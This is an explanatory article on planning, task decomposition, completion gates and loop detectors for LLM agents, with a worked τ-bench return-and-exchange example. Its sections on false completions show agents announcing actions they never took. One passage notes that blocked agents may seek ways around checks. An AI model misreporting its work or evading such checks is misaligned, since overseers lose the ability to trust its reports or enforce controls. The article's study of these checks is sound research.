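# Planning and completion checks in LLM agents: how they work and how their effects are measured

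## What is a goal-layer guardrail in an LLM agent?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent uses such a model to pursue a goal over many steps. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. LLM agents fix software bugs, fill in spreadsheets and handle customers' orders.

A goal-layer guardrail is a check on what an agent plans, how it divides its goal or when it stops. It has three main forms. A planner heuristic is a rule or prompt that shapes or tests a plan. A task decomposer splits the goal into subtasks and sets their order and dependencies. A done-gate is a check that must pass before the system accepts a task as finished.

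### The agent loop

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, treat an LLM agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the software around the model: it supplies the model's context, runs tools, keeps state and decides whether the loop continues. The division matters because a model cannot run anything itself. When it "uses a tool", it writes a structured request that names a function and its arguments, and the harness makes the actual call. One turn of the loop goes like this:

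1. The harness assembles the context, which holds the goal, any rules, descriptions of the available tools and the history so far.
2. The model writes a tool call or a message, sometimes after writing out a plan.
3. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the history.
4. The harness reads a termination signal, which is whatever tells it to continue or stop, and either returns to the first step or ends the run.

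An agent's trajectory is the full record of its run on one task. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that the termination signal comes from the model itself in 13 of 17 widely used agent frameworks. In those frameworks, unless a developer adds another check, the model that does the work also determines when the run ends.

### One task through the loop

A customer-service task from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) shows where the checks fit. In this benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a shop's database through tools. The customer, Mei Davis, has received an order and wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save.

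The shop allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the agent cannot grant the whole request. The correct result is for the agent to tell her that the exchange would save $41.64, then return the bottle for a $54.04 refund.

In a successful run, the agent finds the customer's account from her name and zip code, fetches the order and searches the catalogue for cheaper beds and chairs. It then works out the two amounts, reports them, asks for an explicit yes and submits the return. Only the return changes the database, and the agent cannot undo it.

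A task decomposer would act near the start. The one in *ReflexGrad* (2025) makes a single model call that expands the instruction into three to eight subgoals, and the harness then tracks each as pending, active, done or failed. Such a list guards against forgetting, which was a weakness of the agents of the time. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed runs by an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, and attributed 19% of them to the agent only partly resolving requests with several parts.

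In Mei Davis's case, however, finishing either "return the bottle" or "exchange the bed and chair" makes the other impossible, so the obvious list, which treats them as independent jobs, is wrong. A good decomposition would put "compare the savings" first and mark the two jobs as alternatives. A decomposer can therefore catch a forgotten item or a hidden dependency, but it can also introduce an error that the original request did not contain.

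A planner heuristic would act on the plan before the agent carries it out. A simple one is a precondition rule that the order's status must be "delivered" before any return or exchange. Suppose the plan is to return the bottle and then exchange the furniture. The return changes the status to "return requested", so the exchange would break the rule. A check that covers the whole plan finds this conflict while the agent can still choose what to do. *SAGE* (2026), a planner for agents that control a body such as a household robot, checks preconditions this way with fixed rules, without calling a model, in 0.008 milliseconds per plan.

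The shop's exchange tool contains the same test and returns an error for any order whose status is not "delivered". But the error comes only after the first change has gone through, so if the agent exchanges the furniture first, the better option is no longer available. Yao and colleagues recorded the same type of failure with another customer, who wanted to exchange two items from one order. The agent submitted an exchange for one item, and the shop's rule then blocked the other.

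The done-gate acts last, when the agent claims to have finished, and it has to establish more than that the tool call went through. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four states: an attempted action, which the agent has issued; an accepted call, which the interface has acknowledged; a committed effect, which has reached the target record; and a verified effect, which has also passed a check against the requirement. For Mei Davis, a done-gate could read the order record, confirm that the status is "return requested" and that the returned item is the bottle, then search the agent's messages for both amounts. It would catch an agent that announced a return it never submitted or didn't mention the $41.64.

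*StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, uses a strict gate of this kind. When the agent calls "finish", the harness starts a separate checker that receives the original instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's plan, messages or reasons for stopping. If the checker finds a gap, the agent goes back to fix it, for up to three rounds. More rounds would not help an agent that had already exchanged the furniture, because the gate can find that mistake but cannot undo it.

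The weak points in this example also occur well outside shops. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 types of agent fault drawn from 55 earlier studies. These faults include circular reasoning and faulty task structuring, both of which arise during planning, and stopping too early, which can arise during planning or execution.

### How these checks differ from other guardrails

Most writing on AI safety uses "guardrail" in a different sense, for filters on unsafe or off-topic behavior. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) describes guardrails as programmable rules that sit between users and a model. Its example is NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, which keeps a conversation on topic, blocks misinformation and inappropriate content, and prevents the model from running malicious code. Newer work applies the same idea to actions. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a guard model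 that labels a proposed action, or a whole trajectory, as safe or unsafe. A run that exchanged Mei Davis's furniture first would pass such filters because it stays on topic and harms nobody, even though she gets the worse of her two options.

Permission limits also miss the error, because the shop's agent is allowed to use both the return tool and the exchange tool, and its mistake is choosing the wrong one. *ElephantBroker* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into domains and gives each domain a level of autonomy, so that a coding agent may never start a financial transaction and needs approval before it changes code in a live system. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) favours fixed, symbolic rules for such limits, because a model acting as judge can make violations less likely but cannot rule them out.

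Human approval doesn't always close the gap. The shop's policy requires the customer's explicit yes before any change to the database, and in the failed two-item exchange, the simulated customer said yes to the first item. But she didn't know that the shop allowed only one exchange, so her approval was evidence only that she accepted the action, not that it would get her what she had asked for.

These families differ more in purpose than in mechanism. The precondition check in *SAGE* tests plans, but it also blocked 206 unsafe actions before they reached the simulator. Guo and colleagues place verification (tests, assertions, judge models) and governance (approval gates, isolated environments, spending limits) in a single layer of the harness, because governance determines how the harness acts on the evidence that verification produces about the run. A goal-layer check tests whether a step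 serves the goal or whether the agent has reached it, while a permission check tests whether the agent may take the step at all. A cap on the number of steps does neither, since it stops a run that has gone on too long whether or not the work is done.

### Names and origins

"Goal-layer cognitive guardrail" is not a settled term. Most papers use the terms "harness", "planning", "verification" and "termination" instead, and they have several names for the done-gate. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "completion gates", *StateAct* uses "finish gate", and *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) uses "verify-gated completion".

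The same name can also refer to different mechanisms. The finish gate in *Mingbird* (2026), a harness for small open models, combines six interventions, including a refusal when the agent has done no work, a test run, a check that the plan is complete and a reminder that repeats the task text. Zhang and colleagues study completion gates that send the agent back to check its own work, and they classify inspection by a separate model as another layer, "independent review". By their definitions, the finish gate in *StateAct* would be closer to a review than to a gate. A finding about "gates" in one paper may therefore not apply to the gates in another.

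The loop dates to October 2022, when *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted Google's PaLM-540B model to alternate between written thoughts, actions and observations. To answer questions from Wikipedia, the model could search for a page, look up a phrase, or finish with an answer, so the termination signal was one of the model's own actions from the start. The paper also describes a typical stall-like fault, in which the model gets stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed ReAct's results to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, rather than to alternating thought with action.

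In plan-first prompting, which spread in 2023, the model writes the whole plan before taking any action. A typical prompt, which *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) reproduces, instructs the model to list numbered subtasks without executing any of them. In a variant that already amounts to a simple task decomposer, the model produces a graph linking each subtask to the ones it depends on.

*Reflexion* (March 2023) is a method for retrying a task after a failure. It turns a success signal or a score into a short written summary and adds the summary to the context for the next attempt. Yao, Shinn and colleagues left it out of their customer-service tests because it needs another attempt, and a real agent gets only one chance with a customer.

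In 2023, AutoGPT and similar open-source programs ran the loop on broad goals with few constraints. They drew wide attention, but in *"Goldilocks" Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital later judged AutoGPT "too general and unconstrained" to do useful work reliably. The firm said the next group of agents had structures that kept them on task, which it called guardrails, in a sense close to the one used here.

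In 2025 and 2026 researchers began to study the harness itself. Guo and colleagues describe a shift of effort from wording prompts, to managing what enters the context, to controlling execution, and most recently to training models in agent behaviour, though all four continue. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) cite a count in which 42 of 70 open-source agent projects still used a plain, unstructured loop. They also observe that the dominant frameworks treat the agent's report that it has finished as the outcome, and start later steps on that basis.

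### Four outcomes of a gated run

Evaluators judge a done-gate by comparing its results with those of an oracle, an independent test, hidden from the agent, that checks whether the agent really did the task. A run that passes the oracle is a verified success, regardless of the agent's claim or the gate's result. If the agent claims to be finished but the run fails the oracle, the result is a false completion. Combining the oracle's result with the gate's final result gives four cases, shown here with Mei Davis's order.

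| | Gate accepts | Gate rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Oracle: correct** | **Released verified success.** The agent returned the bottle and gave both amounts, and the gate confirmed it. | **Withheld correct work.** The agent did the same, but the gate's checklist also required an exchange. |
| **Oracle: incorrect** | **False pass.** The agent returned the bottle but never mentioned the $41.64, and the gate looked only at the database. | **Caught false completion.** The agent announced a return that it had never submitted, and the gate found the order unchanged. |

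A gate can easily withhold a pass from a correct run by accident. If it copies its checklist from the customer's first sentence, it will check for both a return and an exchange, and no correct run can satisfy it. A false pass is harder to notice because, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out, the system reports success, the records look right and nothing raises an alarm.

A stall is a run that stops without claiming success. The table leaves out stalls because the gate has no claim to check. For example, an agent would stall if it used all 30 actions *τ-bench* allowed per task without saying it was done. If the agent does claim success but the gate keeps rejecting correct work until the run reaches its limit, the run counts as withheld correct work.

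Most oracles in this field come from benchmarks, and three benchmarks appear repeatedly. *τ²-bench*, by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), extends *τ-bench* to 279 customer-service tasks in retail, airline and telecom settings. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer also has tools, and the evaluator checks the final state of the accounts and the phone. SWE-bench gives an agent a code repository with a reported problem and runs tests on the repository after the agent changes it. Terminal-Bench sets command-line tasks, such as configuring a system or migrating a database, and grades the results automatically.

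An oracle can also score runs incorrectly. For Mei Davis's task, it compares the final database with the expected one and searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that submitted the return without waiting for her to confirm would break the shop's policy and still score as a success. Errors also occur in the other direction. Yao, Shinn and colleagues checked 40 failed runs by hand and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then corrected.

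## What do planner heuristics and plan checks do?

Planner heuristics and plan checks are meant to catch errors while the agent can still change its plan. Precondition checks, like the order-status rule in Mei Davis's case, test each action before it runs. Symbolic planners use a search program instead of the language model to order the steps. Stall and loop detectors monitor the run and prompt the agent to make a new plan when it repeats itself or stops making progress.

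### Precondition checks

A precondition check uses a record of the current state and a table of what each action requires and changes. In *SAGE*, the planner for household robots, the state record has five fields: where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, what is open and what is switched on. The rules are about 250 lines of ordinary code.

After the model writes a plan and before the robot moves, the harness checks the plan one action at a time. If an action's preconditions hold, the harness applies the action's effects to the record and moves to the next one. Otherwise it stops and returns a reason from a fixed list, such as trying to pick up an object without finding it first.

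Suppose the goal is to put an apple in a closed fridge, and the model writes a three-step plan. SAGE's main rules would treat it like this:

| Step | Action | What it requires | Record before the step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the apple | Nothing | Nothing found, held or open | Passes; the apple is now found |
| 2 | Pick up the apple | A found object and an empty hand | Apple found, hand empty | Passes; the robot now holds the apple |
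| 3 | Put the apple in the fridge | An open fridge | Apple held, fridge closed | Fails; the check stops here |

The model receives the reason the plan failed the check and rewrites the steps. In a repaired plan, the agent would go to the fridge, find it and open it before putting the apple inside. The harness would check the new steps in the same way.

If a step fails during execution, the harness replays the completed steps through the same rules to work out the current state. The model then rewrites only the rest of the failed subgoal and leaves later subgoals unchanged. SAGE's developers, at the Korea Electronics Technology Institute, tested this by injecting one failure into each task. Every planner recovered every time, but SAGE needed an average of 1.18 model calls to recover, against 2.87 to 3.71 for planners that rewrote the whole remaining plan.

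A plan can pass this check and still miss the goal. For example, the first two steps above would pass on their own but leave the robot in the kitchen holding an apple.

The rules can also be wrong or incomplete. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a similar check on 9,930 shell commands, the text commands that coding agents use to control a computer. Before each command runs, the check examines its syntax, whether the program exists and whether the program's help text lists the options used. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also flagged 10.0% of valid ones. The syntax and program checks caught half of the invalid commands. All the false alarms came from the options check, which depends on how complete the help texts are.

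### What the check changed in SAGE's tests

The SAGE paper, published in September 2026, tested the check with four small open models on 38 tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulated home. The check blocked 206 "unsafe" actions. These actions broke a precondition, for example by placing an object into a closed container, and few would have hurt anyone.

The clearest gain was for a planner that writes the whole plan in one model call and has no checks of its own. The simulator accepted 10.7 percentage points more of its steps. The simulator does not use SAGE's rules, so this gain does not just show that the plans fit those rules better. Three other planners gained between 1.6 and 8.1 points, but none of those gains was statistically significant. These planners already made fewer errors of this type, so there were fewer for the check to catch.

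A plan check can increase the number of accepted steps without increasing the number of finished tasks. The developers also ran SAGE with and without the check on 305 tasks from VirtualHome, a separate benchmark with its own scoring. The check removed redundant steps from every model's plans. Executability scores rose by 3.6 and 3.7 points for the two smaller models and fell by 1.5 points for the largest. The share of correct results did not change.

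On the standard benchmark of 75 household tasks, the full SAGE system tied with the strongest baselines, scoring 0.870 against 0.878 with one model. The score measures completeness, the share of a task's relevant objects that the plan touches. Every strong baseline already had a perfect score on 52% of the test cases. The developers then combined tasks into 74 harder ones with two or three goals each, and SAGE beat the strongest baseline by an average of 0.121. This lead is more informative than the tie, but completeness doesn't measure whether the plan does the right things with the objects.

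The developers found that the available tools for checking whether the robot had reached its goal were unreliable. One passed only 8% of the reference plans, an extreme case of a wider problem. So two people judged 72 results without knowing which planner had produced them. They rated 53% of SAGE's results as successes, compared with 40% of the one-call planner's. The sample is small, and one of the two judges was an author.

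SAGE as a whole used about seven times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the one-call plan. The extra tokens come from the model calls that split the goal, expand each subgoal and repair rejected steps.

### A model or a rule as the checker

Developers have to write the rules for a symbolic check or extract them from logs of past actions, as SAGE's developers did for 14 of its 16 household rules. In *VerAct*, Nguyen found that asking a language model to review each action instead lowered performance by 41%, and attributed 62.9% of the trouble to confusion about time and 33.5% to arithmetic errors. VerAct therefore lets the model propose actions but leaves the decision to a symbolic layer. Across 28,080 episodes with four models, this design reached 80.1% success without breaking a constraint, compared with 15.4% for guardrails based on generated code.

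The choice of constraints favours the symbolic layer. Nguyen's examples are medication limits, financial thresholds and operational prerequisites. To decide whether another dose would exceed a daily limit, a checker has to add up the doses in the right period. Ordinary code does this exactly, but a language model may not. The absence of violations also follows almost directly from the design: if the rules cover every constraint in the test, they block every forbidden action. The 80.1% is more informative, since it shows that agents usually found a permitted way to finish. These results are weak evidence about requirements that are hard to write as exact rules, such as whether a reply answers a customer's question.

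A reviewer can also fail because it lacks information. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or assigning hospital beds, and ended each episode at the first impossible action. In one version, a second call to the same model reviewed every proposed action. Impossible actions ended 66% of episodes on solvable tasks with the reviewer and 67% without it.

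The reviewer also raised the share of episodes that failed by running out of calls from 0.6% to 15.0%, because each rejected proposal used one up. It had only the same history as the agent and could not inspect the environment, so it could not independently detect when the agent was wrong about the current state. The models were also older, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families.

Training can make a model a better checker. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, 2026) used a model to choose among possible actions for simulated household agents. An off-the-shelf model brought no improvement, but one trained on many kinds of failure raised performance on the hardest tasks by up to 36% relative to a strong baseline. Where fixed rules apply, they need much less computation. In a small pilot, *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) combined rules with optional model judges, and the rules produced eight of the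 nine corrections with no extra model computation.

After any checker blocks an action, the agent still has to find a better action. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten command-line agents repaired only about 49% of the faulty solutions that their own checks had caught. An agent may also look for a way around the block. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as part of a "verifier tax", in which a system can block most unsafe actions and still complete few tasks safely. The finding comes from one unreplicated study, *The Verifier Tax* by Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, which tested two small models on *τ-bench*.

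*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* tested stronger models on retail and airline service tasks and found no such loss in task completion. Its system, Agent-C, enforces rules about the order of actions. When the model begins to produce a forbidden action, Agent-C backs up and has it generate a permitted one instead. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the score for useful task completion rose from 66.1% to 69.3%. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern. The two studies used different models and enforcement methods, so the reason for the better result is unclear.

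### Symbolic planners

A symbolic planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal. It needs the same information as a precondition check, but it constructs the plan instead of testing one. Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, built such a planner into a tool-using agent, which works in four steps:

1. Fixed code turns the description of each tool into a formal action. The tool's required inputs become preconditions, and its outputs become effects.
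2. A language model reads the user's request and lists the results it asks for.
3. A search program finds the shortest sequence of actions that produces all of those results.
4. A language model chooses where each argument comes from and proposes any missing calls, and fixed code checks every call before it runs.

A request for next Monday's weather in Paris and Nice, and Tuesday's in Nice, takes seven tool calls: two to look up the cities, two to work out the dates and three to get the forecasts. The plan is made before the tools return anything, so the planner tracks only whether coordinates and a date are available, not which city or day they belong to. Its plan therefore has five actions: one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. During execution, the model proposes the second city lookup and the second date lookup, and the harness accepts them if the rest of the plan remains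 valid.

The search runs at the start of each user turn. It runs again if a call fails, doesn't return an expected output or returns something that a separate verifier rejects. If the search explores every reachable state without finding a plan, this proves that no plan exists, at least under the program's description of the tools. Language models rarely reach that conclusion themselves. In the puzzles of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the models recognised an impossible task in 32 of 360 episodes.

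Shrestha and colleagues tested what the search contributed by replacing it and leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. One replacement was a language model that received the same planning problem and had one chance to repair an invalid plan. The other was a simpler program that works backwards from the requested results, adding whatever tools supply the missing inputs. It does not account for cases where one action undoes a condition that another needs. The table gives the change in score, in points, on four tool-use benchmarks with the open model gpt-oss-20b.

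| Replacement for search | ToolSandbox | ComplexFuncBench | BFCL multi-turn | *τ²-bench* retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | −16.8 | −4.4 | −10.0 | −7.9 |
| Simpler program | −3.1 | −0.4 | +0.5 | −1.8 |

All four losses with the language model were statistically clear, but none of the differences with the simpler program were. Most of the benefit therefore came from working out which calls depend on which, and full search added little. Search clearly helped only on the ToolSandbox tasks where a tool needs a device to be in the right state. For instance, sending a message requires mobile service, which an earlier action might have switched off. On those tasks, search scored 8.9 points higher than the simpler program.

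The advantage over a language model was also smaller with stronger models. With GPT-5 mini, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 4.8 points, and only the gain on ToolSandbox was statistically clear.

Mei Davis's order shows a further limit. For the retail tasks, Shrestha and colleagues left the shop's policy out of the formal model and relied on the shop's tools to enforce it. Such a planner would treat a plan to return the bottle and then exchange the furniture as valid, because its model doesn't include the rule that the first action prevents the second.

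### How well current models plan

For years, the argument for using outside planners and verifiers was that LLMs were weak at planning. In a 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that LLMs can't plan but can help with planning in what they called LLM-Modulo frameworks, where the LLM proposes plans and outside verifiers are responsible for their correctness.

Earlier experiments supported the argument. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recount that model-written plans often looked plausible but failed formal validation, especially when researchers disguised the names of actions and objects. Asking the model to criticise its own plans made them worse, while using reliable outside verifiers improved them.

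Recent language models can plan, contrary to earlier claims. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight standard planning domains and gave each model one attempt per task, without tools. A validation program checked every plan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best classical planner solved 234 with up to 30 minutes per task. GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, solved none. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps.

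Familiar names explain only part of this success. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, though GPT-5 fell to 152. The classical planners still use far less computing power, since they run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds.

A validator is still useful, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks and its next plan is not guaranteed to be valid. The tasks also came with a complete formal description of every action and the starting state. Tool-using agents seldom get such a description, and they often have to act before they have all the information they need.

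Acting one step at a time can be harder for a model than planning ahead. With GPT-4o, the best method in the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues solved 77.5% of the solvable puzzles when the model wrote a full plan first, and 40.0% when it acted step by step. The step-by-step agents could have written the same plan and then carried it out, but they usually committed to one action after another. Across all models, they looked at the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. The researchers chose models without special training in reasoning, so the gap may be smaller for current models. These results don't show whether a prewritten plan helps an agent finish real tasks, which would require matched tests with and without the plan.

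### Stall and loop detectors

Even a valid plan can stop working partway through, for example when a button does not respond. The agent may then keep clicking until it runs out of steps. A detector reads the recent actions and their results to catch this early. Li, Paik and Sui (2026), in *LocalLSTC*, describe one for agents that operate a desktop computer with small, locally run models. It uses two main rules:

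- **No progress.** After each step, the harness compares screenshots from before and after the action. If three steps in a row change nothing while the subgoal stays the same, it adds a warning to the model's next prompt. Steps that include typed commands do not count, because a command can do useful work without changing the screen.
- **Repetition.** Before each action, the harness compares it with earlier ones. It blocks the third identical mouse or keyboard action in a row. It also blocks an action that has already produced the same result several times: three for commands and calls to an application's software interface, five for mouse and keyboard actions. The model then receives an instruction to change its target, tool or approach.

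Both rules give the model a reason to write a new plan but do not write one themselves. If three such events occur in a row, the harness ends the run as a failure. A rejected claim of completion also counts as one.

An agent that rewords its subgoal at every step would never trigger the no-progress rule, because the harness compares the text of subgoals exactly, apart from spacing. The agent would still trigger the repetition rule if it kept repeating the same action.

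Li and colleagues tested the stall and loop handling with the model Qwen3.5-9B on the 369 tasks of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. Removing it lowered the success rate from 47.6% to 45.1%, the smallest drop from removing any single component. Removing the part that carries the current subgoal from step to step lowered the rate by 9.6 percentage points.

The 2.5-point difference could be due to chance. The version without the handling was run only once, and two runs of the full system in a related test with a 50-step limit had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Stalls and repetition occurred in only 4.5% of tasks, and the average score on those tasks was 34.3%, so those tasks contributed about 1.5 points to the overall result.

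The effect on efficiency was larger. Without the handling, the average task took 29.8 steps instead of 26.1, used 13% more tokens and lasted 517 seconds instead of 390.

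## When does splitting a goal into subtasks help?

A task decomposer can improve an agent's work by reducing how much the model has to handle at once and by creating points where the harness can check one piece of work before the next builds on it. It also adds the risk that the list of subtasks is wrong.

Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, write that splitting a goal into subtasks helps if the subtasks' success rates, multiplied together, exceed the success rate on the whole task without a split. They expect this when each subtask comes with a shorter, more relevant context, which makes the right action more likely.

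Splitting a goal into subtasks can raise an agent's success rate, but the gain depends on the list of subtasks being complete. Suppose an agent finishes 60% of tasks without a split. With four subtasks that each succeed 90% of the time, it would finish 65.6%. But if one list in ten omits something the goal needs, the total falls to 59.0%, slightly worse than not splitting.

### How small errors add up

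The same multiplication shows why long tasks are hard. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If checks catch 60% of the errors and the agent repairs half of those, the checks remove 30% of all errors. That repair rate is close to the 49% of the command-line agents described earlier.

| Case | Success per step | All 100 steps succeed |
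|---|---|---|
| No checks | 99% | 36.6% |
| Checks catch 60% of errors, and the agent repairs half of those | 99.3% | 49.5% |
| The same checks, but one plan in ten omits a needed subtask | 99.3% | 44.6% |

If the agent repaired every error the checks caught, the total would be 67.0%. But the benefit of the checks would disappear if 26% of plans omitted a subtask. Checks on individual steps cannot recover this loss, because a missing subtask has no step to check.

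The calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that earlier steps don't affect later ones, and that a single error makes the whole run fail. None of these assumptions holds for real tasks. For example, suppose steps succeed 99.9% of the time in half of all tasks and 98.1% of the time in the other half. The average is still 99%, but the agent would finish 52.6% of tasks instead of 36.6%.

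In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) compared the success rates predicted by multiplying subtask success rates with the rates they measured. They gave 19 models jobs that involved calling web services, either as single subtasks or as chains of up to 20. Success fell from 93% on single subtasks to 74% on the 20-subtask chains, excluding chains that no model could pass. On the 20-subtask chains, success was 33 percentage points higher than multiplication predicted.

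Part of this gap probably comes from the design of the chains. Only some subtasks depended on earlier ones, and a typical successful run on a 20-subtask chain needed just 14 calls, so the agents could skip some of the work. In 77% of the failed runs, the agent brought the system to the correct final state but delivered the answer incorrectly, which doesn't look like a slow build-up of errors.

Results can also fall below the prediction. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. Raising that rate to the fourth power predicts 33.0% for tasks about four times as long, but the model completed 22.2%. The paper attributes such gaps to agents persisting in their errors. Persisting in an error can lower the success rate only when the agent could otherwise have recovered, because a run that needs every step to be right has already failed at its first error. The longer tasks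 may also have been harder from the start. Another model, GLM-4.5 Air, stopped before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term "self-conditioning" for an effect in which earlier mistakes in the context make later ones more likely. From annotated failures, it estimates that something similar occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. These estimates are rough because judging whether a step was correct on such tasks is subjective. If they are about right, splitting a goal could help when each subtask starts with a fresh context that doesn't contain the earlier mistakes.

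### One list at the start

The simplest decomposer writes the whole list of subtasks before the agent acts. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) calls this proactive decomposition and contrasts it with progressive decomposition, in which the agent refines or extends the plan as results come in.

*ReflexGrad* uses a proactive decomposer that writes three to eight subgoals. For the task "cool some pan and put it in countertop", it listed six: locate the pan, pick it up, find a cooling method, cool the pan, find the countertop and place the pan there. *ReflexGrad* prompts the decomposer to use general wording, such as "cool the object" instead of "put the object in the fridge", so that the list doesn't commit the agent to a method that may not be available.

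For each subgoal, the harness records the status, the attempts, the last action and the reasons for any failure. It marks a subgoal as failed only after several attempts, and it can roll back to an earlier subgoal if a diagnosis shows that the agent is working on the wrong one.

Two other processes revise the agent's approach. A fast one rewrites the agent's strategy every three steps. A slow one starts after five low progress scores in a row, looks for their cause and writes one to three corrective subgoals. GPT-5 completed 88.1% of 134 ALFWorld tasks with the full system, compared with 46.3% without it.

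The ablations do not show how much of this gain comes from the list, because none of them removed the decomposer alone. In an early test on nine tasks, the system completed three with only written reflections on past failures, four with only strategy updates and six with both. Later tests varied how often the fast and slow processes ran.

A bad list of subtasks can make an agent fail almost every time. In one design variant, the developers added notes from earlier attempts to the decomposer's prompt, and success fell from about 78% to about 0%. The notes described successes, but the prompt included an instruction to learn from failures, and the model produced lists for the wrong task.

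A list of subtasks written at the start works best when the agent can predict what it will find. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes a study of tool-calling tasks with well-defined data. Agents that wrote a full plan and revised it only when necessary were as accurate as agents that reasoned anew before every action, and they used one-third to one-half as many tokens. Chen and colleagues note that the study doesn't directly test whether predictability makes the difference, and that nobody has yet run a clean test.

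### Splitting only after a failure

An agent can also attempt the whole task first and split it only if that fails. Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, built an early system of this kind:

1. The harness gives the whole task to an executor, a model that acts step by step.
2. The executor works until it reports "task completed" or "task failed", or reaches its step limit.
3. After a failure, a planner model writes a short list of subtasks, usually three to five, and joins them with AND or OR.
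4. The harness applies the same procedure to each subtask, down to a maximum depth of three or four levels.

Subtasks joined by AND must all succeed, in order. If they are joined by OR, one success is enough, which suits a search. For example, an agent looking for a mug could check the countertop OR the cabinet, and would open the cabinet only if there was no mug on the countertop.

Prasad and colleagues tested the system with GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated shopping site) and TextCraft (a game in which the agent crafts items from recipes). The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

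| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit split (ReAct) | 43.3 | 32 | 19 |
| No split, with retries of the whole task | 47.8 | 30 | 15 |
| One split at the start | 43.3 | 17 | 27 |
| Split only after a failure (ADaPT) | 71.6 | 44 | 52 |

Splitting the task once at the start made no difference on ALFWorld and nearly halved success on WebShop. It helped on TextCraft, where a recipe already divides the task into parts. Retrying the whole task with a similar number of model calls brought little or no gain, so extra attempts alone do not explain ADaPT's results. The comparison between ADaPT and the single split is harder to interpret, because the single-split method could not respond when a subtask failed and often used fewer calls.

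ADaPT split harder tasks further. In its successful runs on TextCraft, it split recipes with two levels of ingredients to an average depth of 1.9 and recipes with three levels to an average depth of 2.8. It succeeded on 78.2% of the two-level recipes, compared with 26.9% for ReAct, and on 38.7% of the three-level recipes, compared with 1.8% for ReAct. The gain in percentage points was therefore smaller on the harder recipes.

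The method depends on the executor to recognise its own failures. If the executor wrongly reports "task completed", the harness never calls the planner. Prasad and colleagues found that the reports closely matched the true results, but the games they used describe the outcome of each action in text, and many real tasks give much less feedback.

### Procedures written in advance

People often already know a good procedure, and a developer can supply it instead of asking the model to invent one. A hierarchical task network stores such procedures as methods. Each method names a task and lists, in order, the subtasks that replace it. Those subtasks may have their own methods, and the splitting ends at tasks the agent can carry out directly. Planning researchers have used this kind of knowledge for almost 50 years.

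In the travel example that Hsiao and colleagues give, the task "process user request" becomes four subtasks: understand the request, choose a departing flight, choose a returning flight and choose accommodation. Choosing the departing flight then becomes two smaller tasks, learning how the flight tool works and writing the chosen flight in a notes file. Their system, ProcLLM, runs the network like this:

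1. The harness looks at the first task on the list. If a method matches, it puts that method's subtasks in the task's place, and repeats this until the first task needs no further splitting.
2. The model receives that task and the current files, and either reads or changes a file or requests a check.
3. If it requests a check, another model call compares the files with a written condition, such as that the notes contain a suitable flight number and its cost.
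4. If the check passes, the harness removes the task and returns to the first step. Otherwise, the agent receives feedback and continues.

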